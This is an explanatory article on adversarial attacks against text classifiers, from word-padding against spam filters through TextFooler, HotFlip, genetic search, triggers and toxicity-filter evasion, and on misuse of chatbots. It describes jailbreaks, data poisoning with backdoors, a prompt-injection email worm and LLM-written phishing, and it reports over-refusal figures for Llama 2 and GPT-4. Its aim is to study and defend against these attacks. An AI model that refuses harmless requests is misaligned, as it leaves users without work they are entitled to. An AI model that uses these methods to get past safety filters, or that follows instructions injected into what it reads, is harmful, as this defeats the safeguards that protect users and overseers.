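# Adversarial attacks on language systems and the malicious use of language models

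## What it means to fool a language system and to misuse one

A language system is a program that takes in or produces human language, such as a spam filter, translation service or chatbot. Someone who means harm can word a text so that the program gets it wrong, which researchers call an adversarial attack. They can also misuse a program that works well, without altering it, for fraud, propaganda or other harmful ends. Research on attacks is much older than research on the misuse of chatbots. The two fields now overlap, largely because safeguards against misuse are often language systems too, and people can fool them.

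Spam is the oldest example of the attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took a standard spam filter of the time and worked out the cheapest way past it. The filter learned from old mail how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate messages, and then added up the evidence:

score = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

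The filter blocked a message when the total passed a threshold. A word ten times as common in spam as in ordinary mail adds about 2.3 to the total, and a word ten times as common in ordinary mail subtracts the same amount, so a spammer can offset a suspicious word by adding an ordinary one, without changing the sales pitch. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With no tampering, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

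*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) describes how a researcher named Hazell had OpenAI's GPT models write phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a file or giving something away) to 600 British Members of Parliament. Hazell gave the model each member's Wikipedia article as background, and the emails asked recipients to open an attached document. Hazell estimated that Anthropic's model Claude could write 1,000 such emails in about two hours for $10. He showed examples but did not measure how good the emails were, so the demonstration provides evidence about feasibility and price, but hardly any about how many people would fall for them.

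The spam filter made a mistake, while the chatbot wrote the letter its user wanted, so the two problems need different fixes. If the filter judged reworded messages correctly, the spammer's trick would stop working. But a chatbot that gets better at writing also gets better at writing fraudulent letters, so someone has to stop it from writing them.

### Classifiers and language models

A spam filter is a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate" for email or "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Most classifiers also give each class a confidence score, which rises with the strength of the evidence for that class. An attacker who can see the score has a great advantage over one who sees only the verdict, because they can tell whether a small change to the text is helping even when the verdict stays the same.

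A modern classifier or chatbot first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a word vector for each token. A word vector is a list of numbers, learned in training, that tends to be close to the vectors of words people use in similar ways, such as "film" and "movie". Attackers use word vectors to find candidates for replacing a word, although words with nearby vectors aren't always synonyms ("good" and "bad" are also used in similar ways).

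A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. Most large ones learn to predict the next token from those before it, and they generate text by doing this repeatedly. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that predicting the next token is a different goal from what users want, a program that follows instructions usefully and safely. A model that has only learned to continue web text follows instructions badly and reproduces the abuse and prejudice in that text.

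Developers close part of that gap by fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Some examples pair instructions with good answers. Others record which of two answers to the same request people prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training, and an answer that declines a request is called a refusal.

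A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Mozes and colleagues report a 2023 test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Meta's Llama 2 refused almost 40% of them outright, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6%. The testers blamed an over-reliance on single words, which is much the same problem the spam filter had.

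### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether someone can fool a spam filter depends on who is trying. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) sort the goals by the kind of damage involved. A spammer who gets a message through leaves the filter working for everyone else. A saboteur may want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off. A spy may want to extract private information about the system or its users.

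Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and calculate which change to the input would do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box tests show how much harm an attack could do in the worst case, so they are useful even when no real attacker has such access. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target, since anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it reads emails and was trained on them. An attacker with partial knowledge, such as what kind of program the target is, can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and try the same inputs on the target.

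Early spam research suggests how much access to a filter's decisions helps an attacker. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls adding random words to a spam message with no feedback from the filter, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Graham-Cumming then added a remote image that revealed when a message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. After 10,000 messages to one user, this method found a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. The attack was useless in practice because the user could stop it by switching off remote images.

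In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek made a more careful measurement, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. An attacker without feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words. An attacker who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Dalvi's all-knowing spammer got everything through with 20 words, but on different mail and against a different filter, so only the gap between 150 and 30 is a reliable comparison.

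Capability covers what the attacker can change, and when. In an attack at use time the trained model stays as it is and the attacker alters the input. The change is a perturbation, and if the model now gets the text wrong although a person would judge it as before, the altered text is an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. In a simplified notation:

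maximise f_wrong(x′) − f_true(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one, f_true is the confidence score of the correct class, and f_wrong is the highest score among the other classes. The function d measures the size of the change, and d_max is its limit. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use the whole allowance to make the error as certain as possible, rather than make the smallest possible change, as is commonly assumed. For images, d is easy to define, for example as the sum of changes in brightness. It is harder to define for text, because a word can't be altered by one per cent as a pixel's brightness can, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

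An attack at training time changes the model itself. Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, the model has a backdoor. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a spam filter called SpamBayes, assuming that it would retrain on incoming mail. They filled attack emails with a whole dictionary, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages that contained them. With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, the filter was no longer worth using. That percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many tokens as all the other mail together.

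Researchers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which it reaches its goal. The rate depends on what they count. Dalvi's synonym attack left 408 of 481 spam messages undetected, or 85%. But 94 of those messages were already getting through before the attack, and excluding them gives 314 of 387, or 81%. Lowd and Meek counted only spam that the filter had been blocking. Graham-Cumming's feedback attack took 10,000 messages to succeed against the one user it targeted, so it is a success if one counts victims and a failure if one counts attempts.

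### From spam filters to chatbots

Spammers were rewording their messages before anybody studied the practice. By 2004, as Dalvi and colleagues note, they were padding emails with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues took the new approach that year of treating the contest as a game between two players, each with costs and gains. They also ran the game for several rounds with a filter that accounted for the spammer's tricks. When the spammer could only add words, the game never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them and they looked innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two values. The weak point was the assumption that each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied a spammer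 who has to probe the filter to find out how it works.

For some years, researchers hoped that classifiers that combine evidence in complicated ways would be harder to fool than filters that add up word scores, whose workings are easy to figure out. Biggio and Roli report that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. But that attack was suited to simple classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then followed the gradient, the direction in which a model's output changes fastest, and beat complicated classifiers as well. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable. Researchers have since had to relearn several times that surviving a weak attack is very little evidence that a defence works.

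Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. They were studying what neural networks had learned, not security, and had expected only visible changes to the objects to alter the answer. Their result made the subject famous, and many later papers date the start of the field to it. Biggio and Roli object that the field began with work on spam in 2004. They have a stake in this, since some of the earlier work is their own, but the record supports them.

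Similar work on text followed, and Mozes and colleagues cite two examples, from 2016 and 2018. Image methods that make a pixel slightly lighter did not carry over directly, because text is discrete and a word can only be changed into another word. So researchers looked for other ways to alter a text. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) sorts these changes by size, from adding a stray space inside a word, to replacing single words, to rephrasing a whole sentence. Word substitution became a search problem with a large literature of its own.

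The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed who the attackers were. Shayegani and colleagues recount that users soon began posting requests on blogs and social media that got the chatbot to produce what its makers had tried to prevent. Such an input, called a jailbreak, gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Early jailbreaks required some imagination and a lot of spare time, but no mathematics.

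### How attack and misuse meet

Mozes and colleagues arranged the field in a loop with three parts. *Threats* come from what language models can do, such as writing phishing emails, malicious code or false news. Developers respond with *prevention measures*, such as safety training and filters that check a model's output. These are safeguards, a word that covers any measure, inside the model or around it, that stops or limits harmful use. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in the prevention measures, and someone who exploits one brings the original threat back. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, and a fraudster might then find a jailbreak that gets the model to write one.

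Spam filters and chatbots share vulnerabilities. A chatbot's output filter is a text classifier, so everything researchers have learned since 2004 about fooling text classifiers applies to it. Safety training gives the model a similar task, since it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it can decide whether to answer. Shayegani and colleagues distinguish attacks on classifiers, which aim for a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which aim for an unsafe one. That distinction holds for the model's answer, but a jailbreak seems to involve both fooling the model and misusing it. The model has to misjudge whether it should help, and then help competently enough for the attacker to benefit.

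The scheme doesn't fit every case. Mozes and colleagues list data poisoning among the threats, although the poisoner attacks the model rather than using it. They treat adversarial examples as earlier history, in a chapter outside the loop. Misuse doesn't always follow the loop either. Their survey mentions WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on GPT-J. GPT-J is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it, and it has no safeguards to get past.

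It also dates from 2023, when much of the evidence was new and unchecked. Of the 15 papers that Mozes and colleagues counted on vulnerabilities, 3 had passed peer review, compared with 27 of 36 on threats. Since then, models that can use tools to read email or browse the web for a user have broadened the threats, the vulnerabilities and the prevention needed. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe a self-spreading email worm that researchers built as a demonstration. It passes from one automated email assistant to the next and steals private data, so the threat now includes what a model does as well as what it writes. The worm spreads by prompt injection, in which an instruction placed in a text causes the model processing it to follow the author's instructions instead of the user's. This vulnerability matters far more once a model reads other people's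 messages and can act on them. Developers therefore have to guard against the documents a model reads as well as the people who type to it, and Li and Fung describe the methods for doing so as first steps.

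## How attackers search for wording that fools a text classifier

A spammer who knew the word scores of a 2004 filter could work out which words to add. Later classifiers are mostly neural networks, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so an attacker can rarely tell in advance which change will work and has to search for it.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

An attack on an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that readers can see every change to a word. Gradients are also less useful for text, because words are discrete. The gradient shows an attacker how to shift a word's vector to increase the classifier's error, but the shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing it with the nearest real word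 may undo the effect or spoil the grammar.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested attacks on both an image classifier and a text classifier. A gradient attack that could shift each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range cut the accuracy of their handwritten-digit classifier from 98.63% to 0.41%. Their spam filter was 98.75% accurate, and in the examples they show, it still caught every spam message they had altered with swapped characters, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. But they had fixed the text edits beforehand, while the image attack searched for the most damaging change. The test is therefore weak evidence of how safe text classifiers are, though it suggests that editing text without such a search is a poor way to attack them.

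### The attack as a search problem

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define a successful attack on a text X as an altered text X′ that meets two conditions:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

F is the classifier, which returns a label. Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. The second condition serves the same purpose as the limit on distance in Biggio and Roli's formula. Without it, an attacker could succeed by changing "good" to "bad" in a positive review, which the classifier would be right to relabel as negative. In practice Sim is another program, so a text can pass the test even though a person would say its meaning has changed.

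Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, split every attack of this kind into four parts:

- The goal is either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. With only two labels, these are the same.
- The allowed changes might be swapping a word for a synonym, or altering a letter.
- The constraints rule out some of the results, for example those with too many altered words.
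- The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order.

The software library *TextAttack* (2020) lets researchers assemble an attack from ready-made parts. Its version of Alzantot's attack, for instance, succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, considers up to eight near-synonyms for each word, and alters at most 20% of the words. Many attacks published under new names differ from an earlier attack in only one part.

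The search method matters because there are too many variants to try them all. A 20-word sentence with eight possible substitutes for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, became a standard comparison for later attacks. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker needs to see the classifier's confidence score as well as its label.

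Take an invented film review, "A dreadful film with a weak script", which a classifier labels negative with a confidence of 0.92. TextFooler first measures how much each word matters, by deleting it and asking the classifier again:

importance of w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Suppose F_Y, the confidence in the original label Y, falls from 0.92 to 0.61 without "dreadful", to 0.80 without "weak" and to 0.91 without "script". The importance of each word is the drop in confidence, so the importances are 0.31, 0.12 and 0.01. If deleting a word flips the label by itself, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. It excludes function words such as "a" and "with" from the ranking because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

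The attack then starts with the most important word, "dreadful", and finds up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction.) Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Suppose the search produces "awful", "frightful", "formidable" and "dread". A part-of-speech filter removes "dread" because it is a noun or a verb rather than an adjective. Next, TextFooler puts each remaining word into the review and uses a separate program, which turns whole sentences into vectors, to compare the new sentence with the original. Suppose "formidable" fails this test.

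Two candidates are left to try on the classifier. If "awful" gives a confidence of 0.90 and "frightful" gives 0.58, neither flips the label. TextFooler keeps "frightful", which lowered the confidence more, and moves on to "weak". If replacing "weak" with "flimsy" then lowers the confidence to 0.41, the classifier labels "A frightful film with a flimsy script" as positive, and the attack stops without changing "script". If several candidates had flipped the label at this step, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original.

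Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. One target was BERT, a language model from 2018, which they had fine-tuned for each task. It was among the strongest classifiers available at the time. On film reviews from the website IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and sent the classifier about 1,134 queries per review. The accuracy of two older kinds of neural network fell from about 90% to 0.3% and 0%.

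TextFooler's success came mostly from ranking words to choose which ones to change. On single sentences from film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Because both versions drew their substitutes from the same source, this comparison is better evidence that the attack finds real weak points than the drop to 11.5% alone.

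Other results in the paper are less favourable to an attacker. On a dataset of real and fake news articles, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 19.3%. It easily made real articles look fake but had much more difficulty making fake articles look real, which is what a propagandist would want. The altered texts also transferred poorly between classifiers. The two older networks correctly labelled about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, so an attacker who can't query the target itself would get only a few reviews past it.

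Many services return a verdict without a score, which would stop TextFooler. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the verdict, because it first finds a text that fools the classifier and then repairs it. The attack swaps in random synonyms, at up to 30% of word positions, until the label flips. It then puts the original words back one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and a further search improves the result.

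### Gradients, genetic search and language models

An attacker with white-box access needn't delete words one by one to find out which of them matter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads text letter by letter. To the classifier, each position in the text is a row of zeros with a single one that marks the letter. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the one from a's place to b's, so the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

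estimated rise in error = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

J is the classifier's error on the correct label, and x_a and x_b are the entries for the two letters at that position. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap from one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation. Testing each swap individually in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take nearly 14,000 runs. HotFlip then builds several promising combinations of swaps in parallel and keeps the best.

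Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, a dataset of short news items on four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters but needed to change 4.18% on average. In one item about the township of Soweto, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a P changed the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

HotFlip did far worse when it swapped whole words instead of single characters. Each substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool their film-review classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples were too rare to be much of a threat. TextFooler had much more success two years later, but it accepted less similar words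 and changed about one word in six in film-review sentences. The classifiers also differed, but the looser limits on word changes probably explain much of the gap.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes a white-box attack that finds the nearest point at which the classifier would change its answer, then picks the synonym that moves the text furthest in that direction. It fooled one IMDB classifier on 99% of reviews while replacing about 3% of the words. Sometimes one replacement was enough. When "slayer" replaced "killer" in a report on the execution of a "school killer", the classifier's confidence that the report was world news fell from 98.2% to 1.6%, and it labelled the report as sports.

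Alzantot and colleagues searched by imitating natural selection, using only the classifier's confidence scores. Their attack makes a population of altered copies of the text, each with a different word replaced, and scores each copy by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then undergoes one more replacement, and the process repeats for up to 20 generations. The attack fooled an IMDB classifier on 97% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, with 14.7% of the words changed. A simpler version that kept adding the best available replacement to a single copy succeeded on 52%. Mixing copies seems to help because some replacements only work in combination.

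Synonym lists ignore context, and neither search method fixes this. They offer the same substitutes for "show" in "show the money" and in "a television show". In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) instead took substitutes from BERT, a masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They used one copy of BERT to attack another. A single run of the model proposes substitutes for every position in the text. These fit the sentence but, like words with nearby vectors, can mean the opposite of the original word, so for reviews Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove opposites.

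The comparison of the three black-box attacks used the same fine-tuned BERT classifiers, which had correctly classified 90.9% of the IMDB reviews and 94.2% of the AG News items before the attacks.

| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | IMDB | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
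| Genetic search | AG News | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | AG News | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | AG News | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

The genetic attack's result for IMDB comes from only 50 reviews, but the difference in queries is large. That difference matters to a real attacker because a service can detect thousands of near-identical requests. All three attacks had to make more changes to news items than to reviews. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier's decision on a long review depends on only a few of its words, so an attacker only has to find and change those.

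Genetic search has since improved. The attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) chose substitutes to suit the surrounding words and cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.24% to 19.51%. A rival attack that used a masked language model cut it only to 36.49%, but changed fewer words (14% against 21%) and needed half as many queries. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack was still 73.17%. The genetic attack also made obvious errors, sometimes replacing "the" with "per". The attacks in the comparison swapped Melbourne for other Australian cities, which changes the facts of a news story. This mistake is likely with word vectors because writers use city names in similar ways.

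### Misspellings, added text and triggers

A misspelling preserves the meaning better than most synonyms, since readers easily correct it. Roth and colleagues describe attacks that imitate typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and attacks that use look-alikes, such as a small l for a capital I or an accented letter for a plain one. Look-alikes can be nearly invisible or very obvious, depending on the font. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, that rank the words by importance, much as TextFooler does, and then misspell the top ones. Meng and Wattenhofer consider such attacks easy to stop with a spelling checker, although a checker works less well against look-alikes that form a real word.

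An attacker can also add to the original text without changing it, as spammers did when they padded their emails. In 2017, Jia and Liang misled reading-comprehension systems, which answer questions about a passage, by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Adding text avoids having to find synonyms that keep the meaning, but their method required a lot of work by hand.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short run of words that would work on any text. They called it a universal trigger and wrote the search as

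minimise, over t, the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over all texts x

where t is the trigger, (t; x) is the text with the trigger in front, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L measures how far the classifier f is from giving it. The search needs white-box access and uses gradients as HotFlip does, but it averages them over a batch of texts. Three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

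Searching for a trigger takes a lot of computation, but once someone publishes one, others can paste it in without any access to the classifier. Triggers also transferred to other classifiers better than TextFooler's rewritten reviews did on at least one task, textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues found triggers for this task using two classifiers and tried them on a third. When the second sentence did follow from the first, putting the word "nobody" in front of it cut the third classifier's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50%.

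They trace this to the training data. The triggers matched known biases in the dataset, so classifiers trained on it tended to rely on the same words instead of comparing the two sentences. That would explain why the trigger worked on a classifier not used in the search.

The early triggers were gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that a search can also produce triggers that look natural to people, which makes them harder to filter out.

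### Toxicity filters

Many of these methods can be used against the filters that websites use to screen comments. In early 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scores how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Within weeks, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine abusive phrases from its demonstration website and altered the insults slightly, for example by doubling a letter or putting a full stop in the middle. The changes lowered the phrases' scores from 79–91% to 2–20%.

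Hosseini and colleagues chose the edits by hand and reported the ones that worked, so their results don't give a success rate. Perspective handled random misspellings fairly well, and an attacker would need a few tries. But an edit that worked on an insult in one phrase tended to work in others, so attackers could collect a dictionary of working misspellings. Perspective also scored harmless phrases too high. Adding "not" to the same nine phrases to negate the insults only lowered their toxicity scores to between 65% and 84%.

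*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested Perspective and seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research with three kinds of automatic edits: changing the spelling of words, adding or removing spaces, and appending harmless words. A combination of two edits defeated all the classifiers that worked with whole words. It did less damage to those that worked with short runs of letters, and it lowered Perspective's scores significantly. A whole-word classifier treats a misspelt insult as an unknown word, while one that works with runs of letters still recognises most of the pieces.

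Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that classifiers that read letters are especially fragile, the opposite of Gröndahl's finding. Both findings can hold because the attackers had different access. Ebrahimi's attack, HotFlip, uses the classifier's gradient to find the single letter change that will do the most harm, while Gröndahl edited text without looking inside the classifier. Attacking a website that keeps its filter's parameters secret is closer to Gröndahl's case.

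The seven classifiers also did worse on unfamiliar datasets, even when no attacker had altered the text. Gröndahl and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, to evaluate the six that sort text into two classes. These scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the kind of text they had learned from, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on other hate-speech datasets.

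Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote new test sentences after a major update to Perspective and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes an attack that mixes harmless words into harmful text. The attack evaded Perspective in 96.5% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the length of the harmful part.

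### Language models as classifiers and as attackers

A website can use a general-purpose language model to detect spam without training a classifier. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested two models in this role, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, and used language models to write the attacks. In their main attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's label. One model explains why the classifier chose that label, a second turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the result is similar enough to the original. If the attempt fails, the models get feedback and try again, up to eight times.

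The table shows how often the attack succeeded on texts the classifier had at first labelled correctly. In each column, the same model was both classifier and attacker.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news statements | 65.5% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |

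A simpler attack from 2023, in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback, succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any of these tests. Sultana and colleagues did not run TextFooler, arguing that modern language models don't reveal the confidence scores it needs. Their tests therefore don't show how well a word-swapping attack that needs only labels would do. Their own attack cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, which is cheap for a message sent to thousands of people but expensive if every message needs its own rewrite.

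The rewritten texts also fooled classifiers that the attack hadn't used. Smaller, specialised classifiers mislabelled between 68% and 100% of the texts that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama. The attack transferred far better than TextFooler did on film reviews, perhaps because it rewrites whole sentences and doesn't depend on how one classifier responds to particular words.

Such strong transfer could also mean that the texts were no longer harmful, and there is some evidence for this. Sultana and colleagues read through their results and found that the altered hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. Some of the fake news had turned into openly fictional scenarios. A classifier may be right to label such a text harmless, in which case the text is not an adversarial example. The similarity check should have caught these cases, but a language model did the checking,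 and Llama gave high similarity scores to spam messages that had lost most of their content. When GPT-4o wrote and checked the texts and Llama only classified them, success fell from 100% to 60.9% on fake news and from 86% to 53% on toxic comments. A stricter checker may account for much of that drop.

In the spam results, the rewriting often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, and a spammer can't make money from a message without them. Sultana and colleagues note that a spammer could put these details back by hand, but they don't report whether the classifier would then recognise the message as spam.

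## Do the altered texts still mean the same to people?

An altered text is an adversarial example only if a person would still give it its old label, and the similarity scores that attacks rely on can be very inaccurate measures of this. In a test by Sultana and colleagues, the program that TextFooler uses to compare sentences gave a similarity of 0.82 out of 1 to two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling it a complete failure. It gave only 0.29 to a spam message and a rewrite that still asked the recipient to ring the same phone number. Researchers therefore need human readers to check whether an attack worked.

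### Four constraints on an altered text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues argued that attacks were hard to compare because researchers defined a successful attack in different ways. They proposed that an altered text should fool the model and also meet up to four constraints, depending on the attacker's situation.

- Meaning: changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
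- Grammar: changing "compare" to "compares" breaks it.
- Overlap: this limits how many characters may change. Scattering digits and symbols through the line breaks it, even if a patient reader can still make out the words.
- Non-suspicion: the text must look as if nobody has tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee" means the same, but a reader may suspect that Shakespeare didn't write "gonna".

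An altered text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label too. One exception is replacing "why" with "wherefore", which preserves a passage's meaning but changes the correct label if the classifier is meant to distinguish modern English from Shakespeare's. A film review can also lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative, and this kind of change matters more for the experiments below.

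Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and Alzantot's genetic attack, which were both supposed to satisfy these constraints. Earlier studies had often asked readers how "similar" two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced errors. Readers who saw a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

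They then made TextFooler stricter. Substitutes needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, whole sentences needed 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected any change that added an error. The meaning ratings rose to about 4, and readers could spot the altered sentences only 58.8% of the time. But the success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word-similarity rule caused most of the drop. Removing it brought the success rate back up to 53–87%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points.

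An attack's published success rate, and its ranking against other attacks, therefore depend heavily on what it accepts as a synonym. But 85% of texts aren't necessarily safe from attack. Strict thresholds probably reject some good substitutes along with the bad ones, because the similarity scores are crude, and an attacker could also rephrase whole sentences. TextFooler had looked stronger than the genetic attack because its rules were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's search (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules), though it needed far more queries.

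### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, point out that Morris's survey had ten participants and that most attacks' own evaluations had even fewer. They recruited 378 adults to judge over 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-swapping attacks. Readers labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

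Readers chose the official label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Since they disagreed with the label on about 11% of the original reviews, the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts. The figure for altered texts is an average, and results differed widely between attacks.

| Attack | Type | Correctly labelled | Suspected of alteration |
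|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |

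Readers labelled the texts from TextFooler, Kuleshov, FGA and IGA about as accurately as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. With only about 210 judgements per attack, a small difference could have gone undetected. Readers did poorly on texts from the attacks that take their substitutes from a masked language model, probably because such models can suggest words with the opposite meaning. For two of these attacks, readers did hardly better than chance.

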